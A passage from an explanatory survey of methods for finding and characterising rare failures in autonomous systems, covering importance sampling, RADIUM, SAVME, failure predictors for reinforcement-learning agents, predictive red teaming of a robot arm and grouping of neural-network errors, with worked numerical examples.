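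Lipkis and Agogino (2023) note in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that, with enough training, the method's best results all become small variations of the same failure. The tree search also has to start again for each initial situation, and the method gives no failure probability. One ACAS X encounter has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this describes one exact sequence of manoeuvres. The actual risk comes from adding up all the similar sequences, which the search does not do.

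### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. It takes the real probabilities of the scenarios, $p(x)$, and a second distribution, $q(x)$, called the proposal, that favours dangerous ones. Each iteration draws a scenario from $q$, simulates it and, if it fails, counts it with a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated failure probability is

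$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Take the braking system from the previous section, which fails in 12% of runs with low sun and in 0.1% of others, on a road where low sun makes up 0.5% of encounters. The developer simulates 10,000 runs, half of them with low sun. About 600 of the low-sun runs fail, each with a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. About five of the others fail, each with a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. The estimate is

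$$\frac{600 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 1.99}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0016$$

which matches the true rate of 0.16%. Without the weights, it would have been 6%.

This proposal still estimates the overall rate poorly. Most of the total comes from five heavily weighted failures, and chance could easily have produced three or seven instead. The typical error is about 0.045 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.040 from 10,000 ordinary runs. A good proposal has to make failures common everywhere they contribute to the total, including in conditions the developer did not suspect.

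The ideal proposal is

$$q^*(x) = \frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the true failure probability. It draws only failures, in their natural proportions, and gives each one a weight of exactly $\mu$, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can use it directly, because it requires knowing $\mu$ and where all the failures are.

Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA's Ames Research Center, approximate this distribution with adaptive stress testing, which finds its peak. They train a failure policy, a network that takes the current state and returns the most likely disturbance on the way to a failure. Unlike the tree search, it works from any starting position. They then simulate new runs, drawing each step's disturbance from the original distribution 5% of the time and from a version centred on the policy's output the other 95%. The 5% share keeps the weight of any single step below 20,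 although the product of the weights over ten steps could in principle still reach 10¹³.

The method was tested on a simple landing problem whose exact failure probability can be calculated. An aircraft approaches the runway for ten steps without steering while random gusts push it sideways, and it fails if it ends up too far to the left or right. The true probability of failure is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and ten million further runs, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo sampling would need about 20 trillion runs for the same precision. The policy also learned both ways of failing, left and right.

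That is a huge reduction, but it was achieved on a problem with two failure modes and no control system. Lipkis and Agogino warn that an incompletely trained policy gives estimates that are too low, which is more dangerous than estimates that are too high, and that accuracy falls in longer runs. They report in their slides that the policy also produced failures in a real system, causing a near-collision in 97% of attempts against ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones.

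*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes another approach, subset simulation, which splits a rare event into stages and estimates its small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, one run in ten might come within 10 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those within 5 metres, and so on for five stages. The estimated probability of the event would then be one in 100,000, but each stage would need only a modest number of runs.

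### Worst, most likely or varied

The right search goal depends on what the developer will do with the result. Suppose that an automated car has these three weaknesses:

| Conditions | How often they cause a collision | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1 encounter in 20,000 | 6 m/s |
| Wet road, pedestrian behind a van | 1 in 30,000 | 5 m/s |
| Dense fog at night | 1 in 2,000,000 | 14 m/s |

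A search for the worst failure finds the fog, which causes fewer than 1% of the collisions. A search for the most likely failure finds low sun, but fixing that alone would leave 40% of the collisions. Only a search for varied failures finds the wet road. Knowing the worst case still helps developers limit where the car may drive, and the most likely failure is a sensible one to fix first. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) argue in *RADIUM* that variety matters most for retraining. If the failures over-represent certain cases, the retrained system fits those cases too closely and becomes less robust elsewhere.

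### RADIUM: sampling failures in proportion

RADIUM takes the probabilities of the environment's parameters, a simulator and a cost $J$ that rises as a run gets worse. A run fails when $J$ reaches a threshold $J^*$. Rather than look for the single highest cost or probability, the method draws samples from a distribution that combines the two:

$$p_{\text{failure}}(\phi) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{-\tau\,[J^* - J(\phi)]_+}$$

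Here $\phi$ is the set of environment parameters and $p_0$ gives their ordinary probabilities. The bracketed term is roughly zero for a failing run and otherwise equals how far the run was from failing.

The factor $\tau$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. At 0, severity has no effect and the samples follow ordinary conditions. For a scenario whose cost is 3 below the threshold, the severity factor is 0.74 when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 0.05 when $\tau$ is 1. The samples can therefore spread out before they settle on failures, which makes them less likely to collect around a single failure.

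Each sampling step works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability above.
2. Move the scenario a little in the direction that raises the probability, and add random noise.
3. Simulate the new scenario, then accept or reject it by a rule that makes the accepted samples follow the formula in the long run.

RADIUM alternates between sampling failures and sampling adjusted versions of the control policy that avoid them, because old failures become less useful once the policy changes. It returns a repaired policy and a set of failures that remain difficult for it.

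Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM in 12 simulated environments, including robot swarms, power grids, drones and two driving tasks (an overtaking manoeuvre and an intersection). The number of environment parameters ranged from 4 for a robot grasping an object to 1,280 for drones in wind. They compared RADIUM with one method that trains on a fixed set of random scenarios, one that follows gradients to the worst failure and one that learns to cause collisions without gradients. RADIUM generally produced the policies with the lowest failure rates. They measured how often the repaired policies failed, not how many kinds of failure each search found, so the results only indirectly support searching for varied failures.

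Gradients helped most in the tasks without cameras. In camera-based tasks, objects that hide one another make the image change abruptly, and the gradients become unreliable. RADIUM can reject the bad steps that result. Gradients also slow each run, from 2.22 to 6.65 seconds in the intersection simulation. At best, they halved the number of iterations RADIUM needed, so with runs three times as long, the total time would still increase. The resulting policies were sometimes better, however.

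They also tried the overtaking task on a one-tenth-scale model car. The original policy failed in 4.4% of 1,000 simulated runs and the repaired one in 0.6%. On the real car, the original policy failed in five of 20 runs (25%) and the repaired one in one of 20 (5%). If the two policies were equally reliable, a difference at least that large in the repaired policy's favour would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The original policy also failed much more often on the real car than in simulation.

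Using gradients requires a simulator that can calculate them, including for the camera images. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own because standard driving simulators such as CARLA can't do this. A version of the method without gradients works with ordinary simulators.

### SAVME: learning where to look and what to simulate

Detailed simulators are slow partly because they calculate shadows, reflections and distant scenery that may not affect the result. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord et al., 2023) learns which scenario parameters tend to cause failures and, at the same time, which simulator settings it can safely turn down.

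The method divides each parameter's range into bins and counts the failures and safe runs in each bin. It uses these counts to form a probability distribution for each bin's failure rate. To choose a bin, it draws one random number from each distribution and takes the bin with the highest number. This is called Thompson sampling. For example, one bin may have produced eight failures in ten runs while another has never been tried. Draws for the first bin average 0.75, and draws for the untried bin are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the method picks the untried bin a quarter of the time.

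It learns the simulator settings in the same way. Each training iteration runs the same scenario twice, once with full detail and once with reduced settings. The reduced settings count as successful if the system fails in both runs or in neither, and the reduced run takes less than a set fraction of the full run's time.

Schlichting and colleagues tested an emergency-braking system with a camera and LiDAR in a commercial simulator. They varied 16 settings, including the simulation rate, shadows and how far the virtual camera could see. The scenarios came from ten types of crash involving automated vehicles, eight for training and two for a later test. After 500 training iterations they ran 100 more with what the method had learned:

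| Time limit for the cheaper run | Runs that found a confirmed failure | Actual time relative to full detail | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios, full detail | 17% | 100% | 1 |
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 9.3 |
| 30% | 74% | 25% | 18.0 |
| 20% | 29% | 22% | 7.9 |

The 18-fold speed-up arose because failures were 4.4 times as frequent and each run took a quarter of the time. It is the best of three results. The 40% and 30% limits led to almost the same running time but very different failure rates, so the outcome may depend a good deal on the particular training run.

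Training takes a lot of computation because every scenario runs twice. Even so, SAVME had found more failures than random sampling after 50 to 80 minutes. On the two new crash types, SAVME found 50 to 100% more failures when it started with the settings already learned than when it learned them from scratch.

SAVME samples bins from the distribution it has learned instead of always choosing the best ones, so it does not keep running the same scenario. But it treats every parameter as independent, so it can miss failures that depend on a combination. Suppose a detector fails when the sun and the pedestrian are on the same side of the road and works when they are on opposite sides. The detector then fails half the time whichever side the sun is on, and half the time whichever side the pedestrian is on, so SAVME cannot find the pattern by counting failures for each parameter separately.

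### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work combines these goals and aims to use fewer detailed tests. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), from MIT and NVIDIA, uses many simple tests to choose a few detailed ones, and favours scenarios that are realistic but unlike the failures already found. In driving, robot-arm and walking-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling or methods that choose each test only for how informative it is.

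*SimFusion* (2026) combines simpler, faster simulations of automated driving with detailed ones, and found failures up to three times as fast as detailed simulation alone. Including its one-time setup, spread over six rounds of testing, it took an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 seconds for a method that used a learned model to choose the tests. It also covered an average of 94% of the kinds of failure in the comparison, the highest overall, so in this case the faster search did not reduce the variety of failures found.

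Papers define a confirmed failure differently. In *SAVME*, a failure is confirmed if it occurs in both the low-compute simulator and the detailed one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is stricter and requires the same failure in three different simulators, though even that cannot show that the failure would happen on a road.

Even a faster search covers only the parameters it is given. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that developers generally choose these parameters without drawing directly on crash records. SAVME took its scenario types from such records, but people still decided which details of each crash the search could vary.

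## Predicting failures without running every test

A detailed simulation can take seconds or minutes, and a trial on a real robot takes longer and can damage the robot. In that time, a fast model can estimate how likely the system is to fail in each of thousands of scenarios, so developers need to run only the ones with the highest estimates. The model has to learn from examples of failure, which are scarce when the system rarely fails.

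### Learning from a system's earlier failures

A trained system may fail too rarely for testers to collect many failures, so *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) also uses failures from earlier in the system's training. The researchers tested agents, which are programs that learn by reinforcement learning to act in an environment. One agent had to keep a simulated human body standing from a given starting pose. It trained for about 300,000 episodes, or runs from start to finish. Afterwards the body fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 30 falls would have taken about 3.3 million episodes. The body had fallen much more often earlier in training, and the training log already contained those falls.

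From this log they trained a failure probability predictor, a small neural network that estimates

$$f(x) \approx P(\text{failure} \mid \text{starting condition } x)$$

Each training example records a starting condition, how far the agent's training had progressed, how much random noise was in its actions, and whether it failed. Including training progress lets the network make a separate estimate for the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues left out the earliest episodes, when failures are very common, and kept the last 200,000. They kept the last 150,000 for a second agent, which drove a simulated racing car and failed if it hit a wall. This agent's starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers.

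To find a failure of the finished agent, the search works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 starting poses at random (or 1,000 tracks for the driving agent).
2. Use the predictor to estimate the failure probability of each one.
3. Run the agent from the pose with the highest estimate.
4. If it doesn't fail, start again with new poses.

Drawing new poses each time keeps the search from getting stuck on one pose that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous. These are the median results for five trained agents of each kind:

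| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing body | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The time savings were smaller because training the predictor also takes time. With training included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the standing body.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. For the standing body, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those starting poses. The predictor can find new poses that resemble the ones that caused earlier failures.

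### Estimating the failure rate

The predictor can also supply the proposal distribution for importance sampling, the method from the previous section that makes failures common and then corrects for it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal is

$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\;p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of the starting condition and $f(x)$ is its true failure probability, for which the predictor's estimate stands in. Suppose the predictor gives a braking car a 4% chance of failure in low sun and 0.01% in high sun. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.01. The procedure draws scenarios from the ordinary distribution and runs each one with a probability equal to its square root, so a low-sun scenario is 20 times as likely to be run as a high-sun one. A failure in low sun then counts 1/0.2 = 5 and a failure in high sun counts 1/0.01 = 100. Multiplying the average count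 per run by the average square root over ordinary scenarios gives the failure rate.

The square root is needed because the same starting condition can lead to either outcome. If the starting condition determined the outcome, $f$ would always be 0 or 1, so the square root would change nothing and the formula would match the ideal proposal given earlier.

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the standing body.

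If the predictor's figures are all off by the same factor, these estimates don't change, because the ranking stays the same and the error cancels out in the final step. Underrating one particular kind of failure is more serious, because a limited number of runs will then usually give too low a failure rate. As a precaution, developers can also run ordinary random tests and use that result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

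The estimates also help developers choose which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked with random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

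### Whether old failures resemble new ones

This approach assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail under similar conditions. If the finished agent's failures are completely unlike those of earlier versions, training the predictor on the earlier failures won't help.

In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) tried the method on a car that had learned to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. One test varied only the car's initial speed, and the other added a patch of road with varying grip, size and position. They found that the predictor's quality depended heavily on how the agent's training had gone. Agents can get worse as well as better during training, so an earlier failure may come from behaviour the finished agent no longer has. Limiting how much the agent could change at each training step helped only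 a little.

They therefore added a second model, a Gaussian mixture, which fits a few bell-shaped distributions to the starting conditions of past failures and draws new test cases from them. Developers can add failures suggested by experts or recorded on the road, and refit the model whenever a test finds another failure. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find a failure, over 100 failures:

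| What varied | Random testing | Predictor | Mixture | Both, in alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Speed and road patch | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The mixture alone did badly in the first test, which Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute to the agent's failures during training being far from those of the finished agent. Alternating between the two models worked well in both tests. But these are easy problems, because only the speed varies and a developer could probably find the failures by trying speeds one after another.

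Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) provide more direct evidence for the assumption in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents for three simple control tasks, using three training algorithms for each. Within a task, failures clustered in similar areas regardless of the algorithm, but some isolated failures occurred outside the clusters. A predictor trained on other agents should therefore find the clusters but may well miss the isolated failures.

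### Correcting the predictor as results arrive

A developer who tests somebody else's system may have no training log. The predictor then has to come from a different agent, called a surrogate, which makes prediction errors matter more. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) correct such a predictor during testing. They run an ordinary random scenario in 20% of tests. In the rest, they draw scenarios until one has a predicted failure probability above 0.5, then run it. After every 5,000 tests they retrain the predictor on the results, but only for two passes through the data, to limit how much it forgets.

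They tried this in three simulated environments, with 150,000 tests in each. They measured the predictor by its average precision, which summarises how well it separates failing scenarios from safe ones (1 is perfect). Average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.16 in a game where three agents chase a fourth, from 0.12 to 0.59 in a navigation task, and from 0.18 to 0.27 for a two-legged walker.

However, the corrected predictor can mostly flag a few kinds of failure. In the chasing game, the share of flagged scenarios that really failed rose from 6% to 25%, but the share of all failures that the predictor flagged fell from 56% to 24%. Without the random tests, the predictor flagged only 10% of all failures. Random tests give every failing scenario some chance of being run, although that chance may be tiny with a realistic number of tests.

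When tests are scarce, there are too few results to retrain a whole network. Yang and colleagues then combine three predictors from different agents and adjust only their weights:

$$f(x) = \alpha_1 f_1(x) + \alpha_2 f_2(x) + \alpha_3 f_3(x)$$

The method combines three predictors using weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. After 10,000 tests, it had an average precision of 0.54 in the navigation task, compared with 0.21 for retraining. But one of the predictors came from the agent under test, and the method mainly had to identify that predictor, eventually giving it a weight of at least 0.92 in every environment. A developer testing an unfamiliar system wouldn't have that predictor. Most developers also couldn't run close to 10,000 tests on a physical robot.

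### Using task difficulty instead of reward

Many testing tools for reinforcement-learning agents look for runs with a low reward, but this works poorly on a well-trained agent. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, every successful run earns 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which runs nearly failed.

Prior Random Testing, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses the tester's knowledge of the task instead of a predictor or past failures. In Cart Pole, for example, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and the pole already leaning and moving. The tester marks these values, and the method tries them early. It places each new test in a wide gap between earlier ones, so the tests gradually cover the whole range and can also find failures that the tester didn't expect.

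They tested agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random runs. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best reward-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft on a pad) | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car (rock a weak car out of a valley) | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
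| Humanoid (make a simulated robot walk) | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

In the Humanoid task, the difference from the best reward-guided method could be due to chance. In Mountain Car, the testers had marked a standing start near the bottom of the valley as hardest, but the failing runs started partway up the slope. Low-reward runs surrounded those failures, so a reward-guided search found them quickly.

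### Predicting a robot arm's weaknesses from edited images

The methods so far still need a simulator or a large number of trials. For a robot arm that works from camera images, building an accurate simulator can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, instead predict how much a change in the surroundings will hurt the arm without running it in those surroundings. (Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.)

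Their arm picks up objects such as blocks and soft toys from a table, using one camera overhead and one on its wrist. They trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and a pink table mat. Both were diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random noise step by step. One could also choose a point for the arm to reach and leave the route to a conventional planner. Under ordinary conditions, each policy succeeded in about 65% of attempts.

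The method, called RoboART, has these steps:

1. **Edit the images.** An image generator changes photographs from the start of ordinary attempts according to a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table. It makes four versions of each, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. **Measure how unusual each image is to the policy.** The policy converts an image into a long list of numbers, written $\phi(o)$, before choosing a movement. The anomaly score is the average distance between this list and the $k$ most similar lists from training:

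$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

3. **Set a threshold.** If the arm succeeds in 65% of ordinary attempts, the threshold is set so that about 35% of ordinary images lie above it. With 100 images kept out of training, it is the 66th-lowest score (101 × 0.65, rounded up).
4. **Predict the success rate.** This is the share of edited images below the threshold. If 90 of 100 images with blue lighting are above it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

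Majumdar and colleagues made predictions for twelve changes: red, green and blue lighting; red, green and blue table backgrounds; four added objects; a person close to the table; and a different table height. They then tested both policies on the real arm, with at least 20 attempts for each change and more than 500 in total.

The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 0.10 for the policy with the planner and 0.19 for the other policy. The rank correlations, which show how well the method ordered the changes from most to least harmful, were 0.8 and 0.7 (1 is a perfect match). With 20 attempts, chance alone shifts a measured success rate by an average of up to about 0.09, so the smaller error is about as low as this experiment could measure. The larger error is about twice what chance would produce, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly within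 the noise too.

### Collecting data where the predictions are worst

Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to decide what to teach the arm. The policy with the planner was predicted to do worst with blue lighting, a blue background and the changed table height. They collected about an hour of demonstrations in each condition, roughly 100 movements, and trained the policy further on 80% old data and 20% new.

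The success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those three conditions. It also rose by a factor of two to five under the red and green lighting and backgrounds, for which no new data had been collected, and it improved under ordinary conditions. The largest factors partly reflect low starting points, since a success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts below about 14%.

The gains in conditions without new data are encouraging, but red light is similar to blue light. The retest did not cover the added objects or the person, so it could not reveal any forgetting in those conditions. The experiment shows that the extra data helped, but there was no comparison policy trained on three hours of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions by prediction.

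### When an anomaly score predicts failure

An anomaly score is useful when a change is visible and moves the policy's internal representations away from those it produced in training. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person beside the table left it about the same, even though the person is a more obvious change to a human observer. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter much more, probably because it compares the policy's representations instead of the raw images.

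Changes that don't appear in the camera images do not affect the score. An object that is heavier than it looks may slip from the gripper, but its extra weight doesn't change the image. The method also uses only the first image of each attempt, so it misses problems that appear once the arm starts moving.

The arm can also fail in familiar scenes, as it does in about a third of ordinary attempts. The threshold only makes the number of flagged images match the number of failures, so the flagged images may not be the ones in which the arm fails. A developer can therefore use the forecast for a condition as a whole but shouldn't rely on it for a single attempt. Images that are unusual for the policy but don't change the movement it outputs make the forecast too pessimistic.

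The edited images have flaws too. Changing the lighting does not move the shadows, and an added object may have a different shape in each of the two camera views because the method edits them separately. To see how much these flaws mattered, Majumdar and colleagues calculated the scores from real photographs of the changed conditions. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. Chance had more influence on this result because there were only about 20 photographs per condition, compared with 100 edited images. Even so, better editing alone may not make the predictions much more accurate.

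A later Google DeepMind system replaces the anomaly score with a simulation of the whole attempt. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a video generator starts from an edited image and predicts what the robot's four cameras would see as its arms move, while the policy responds to the generated video. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. For one policy, the system correctly predicted that added toys would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The predicted success rates were too low overall, so they were better for ranking conditions than for deciding whether the robot was reliable enough.

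The videos can also show why a policy fails. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana, so a developer would know what kind of demonstration to collect. But the generator handles contact with small objects poorly and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. Each simulated attempt lasts only eight seconds, and people still had to judge whether it succeeded.

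Video models' predictions have since come closer to real success rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983, based on 90 matched sessions per policy. The model predicted what would follow from the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. This tests how well the model compares policies in the same sessions, not whether it can predict which new conditions will make one policy fail.

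## From single failures to a region that can be described

A search returns a list of failed runs, such as one in which the detector missed a pedestrian with the sun at 4 degrees and another with the sun at 7 degrees. Developers could retrain the detector on those runs alone, but the list doesn't show which other images to collect. It is also little use on the road, because the car will never meet exactly the same situations again. To choose new training images and to make the car more cautious when it is likely to fail, developers need a description such as "sun below ten degrees and ahead of the car", which also covers new cases.

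A description can be too wide or too narrow. In the earlier braking example, with the sun's elevation spread evenly from 0 to 30 degrees, the sun is below ten degrees in about 333 of 1,000 runs. About 40 of those runs fail, as does about one of the others. "Sun below ten degrees" therefore covers almost every failure, but 88% of the runs it covers are safe. Suppose that adding "and the pedestrian wears pale clothing" leaves 60 runs, of which 30 fail. The failure rate rises from 12% to 50%, but the description now misses 11 of the 41 failures.

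The wider description suits retraining, because extra images of situations that the detector already handles do little harm. For a rule that slows the car, developers may prefer the narrower description, because the wider one would slow the car unnecessarily more often. They would then have to accept that the rule misses some failures.

### Finding errors in recordings without labels

In simulation, a program can check every detection because the simulator supplies the true position of every object. Road recordings lack that information, and labelling them by hand is slow. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) searched unlabelled recordings for missed objects by looking for similar images with different detections.

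Suppose the detector finds a car in one frame but not in the next. Tracking software, which follows a patch of the image from frame to frame, can estimate where the car should be. If no detected box overlaps the estimated one by at least 50%, the system records a suspected miss. It can also compare images from two cameras mounted side by side by shifting each box found in one image to the matching place in the other. Many suspected misses come from faulty tracking or shifting, so a classifier separates real misses from false ones using about a dozen features, such as the size and position of the box and its overlap with neighbouring boxes.

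Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the whole system on video-game images and tested it on KITTI, a public collection of real driving recordings. With the most accurate of three detectors, using the classifier to decide which of the tracking method's suspected misses were real raised average precision from 0.87 to 0.94. With the least accurate detector, it raised average precision from 0.65 to 0.87. For the most accurate detector, the tracking method flagged 1,335 errors and the camera-pair method flagged 1,509. Only 493 errors were flagged by both, so it is worth using both methods.

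Plotting the errors on a map already suggests a condition in which they occur. In recordings from Oxford, several junctions had about twice as many suspected errors per frame as similar-looking ones. A developer could then check whether those junctions face the sun or have trees that hide other cars.

The precision figures cover only suspected misses. As Ramanagopal and colleagues point out, if the detector never finds an object, there is no disagreement to notice. Low sun can easily cause this, because glare may hide a pedestrian from both cameras throughout the approach.

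A slower and more powerful perception system may find some of these objects. In *Technically Speaking* (2022), the robotaxi company Motional describes how it reprocesses its cars' recordings in the cloud, where computing time is not a constraint. It treats the results as correct and records what the cars' own software missed or predicted wrongly. For each moment it also computes hundreds of attributes, such as the speed, lane and distance of nearby vehicles, so engineers can search for errors that occurred under particular conditions. When the company expanded to Santa Monica, its cars met many pedestrians carrying surfboards, which its recordings from other cities had lacked.

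Motional gives no figures for how many errors the comparison finds. The comparison can't reveal an object that both systems miss, and a mistake by the slower system looks like a mistake by the car.

### Grouping similar errors

These methods can produce thousands of error images, too many for engineers to compare by eye. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, which groups error images by what happened inside the network. Two images with the same problem may have very different backgrounds, so comparing pixels would often separate them.

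HUDD starts from the network's wrong output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it. (A neuron is one of the simple computing units that make up the network.) The relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_j z_{jk}}\,R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the next layer and $z_{ik}$ is the contribution that neuron $i$ made to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two earlier neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.45 and 0.15.

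The relevance values for one layer form a heatmap. HUDD measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of error images. It starts with each image in its own group, then repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It sets the number of groups at the point where adding more would barely increase the similarity within each group.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD mainly on networks that monitor drivers. One network, which estimates gaze direction from an image of an eye, made 5,371 errors on its test images. HUDD sorted these errors into 16 groups, so an engineer who looks at five images from each group inspects 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. The share was 4.3% for a traffic-sign network and 22.8% for a network that locates points on a face.

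The gaze groups revealed several problems. In some images the pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions, such as top centre and top right. One group showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no label. Developers would have to add that label before extra images could fix the problem.

To check that the groups had meaningful causes, Fahmy and colleagues looked at the simulator settings behind each image. A group passed if at least one setting varied much less within the group than among all the errors, and its average was close to a value they had marked as risky. For the gaze network, 13 of 15 groups passed, compared with 15 of 17 for a head-position network and 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes. The test was fairly lenient, since half of all possible gaze angles counted as close to a risky one.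 But it also rejected groups with a visible common feature, such as two head-position groups in which the faces showed their teeth. Showing teeth was not on the list of settings and did not occur in the training images.

Grouping works poorly if a component makes few errors on the available images. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, therefore generate new errors and then group them. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. Their autoencoder also takes the type of object as an input (it is "conditional"), so it can turn any list of numbers into an image of, for example, a stop sign.

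The image generator was trained on about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs, with 16 numbers per image that capture features such as brightness, blur and size. The search starts from a random list of 16 numbers and changes it in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the tested classifier's answer worse. It then looks for dense clusters of lists that produce failing images, and treats each cluster as a failure region. Engineers can inspect the image at the centre of a region to see what its failures have in common.

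The tested classifier got 76% of the generated images wrong, compared with 7.8% of images made from random lists. For a more accurate classifier, the figures were 44% and 1.7%. The search pushes every image towards failure, so these figures are not error rates on the road. The differences between signs are more informative. The first classifier failed on 1,997 of 2,000 images of the bicycle-crossing sign but on only 2.6% of images of the no-entry sign, which has a distinctive shape and colour. Failure rates were generally higher for signs with few training images.

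The method failed on small photographs of 100 kinds of object because the autoencoder could produce only blurred images. Road scenes are much more complicated than single signs, so Speth and colleagues' autoencoder would probably not work for them either.

### Whether people describe the groups correctly

A slice is a subset of recorded data that shares a feature and on which the component does worse than average, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. Slice discovery algorithms search for slices in data that nobody has labelled by condition. Two of them, Domino (2022) and PlaneSpot (2023), convert each image into a list of numbers and group images with similar lists and similar errors. Someone still has to describe each group in words.

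Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. For each group, the students wrote down what kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on. For comparison, a third of the groups were random selections of errors.

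The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description and ran the network on them. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on the object in general. They could test 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
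| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study was also small, and its participants were not specialists in the subject of the photographs.

Descriptions of groups that looked consistent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched what a person had written, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select errors. Suppose a detector finds 380 of 400 snowy stop signs and misses 20. An algorithm may return only those 20, and anyone who sees them will conclude that the detector fails in snow, even though it finds 95% of snowy signs.

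People also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. A developer who acted on one person's description could spend weeks collecting images of a condition that the detector already handles.

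### Rules over scenario parameters

In simulation, a program can write the description itself, because it has the parameter values behind every image. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, did this for a car detector, using images from a video game. Their method has these steps:

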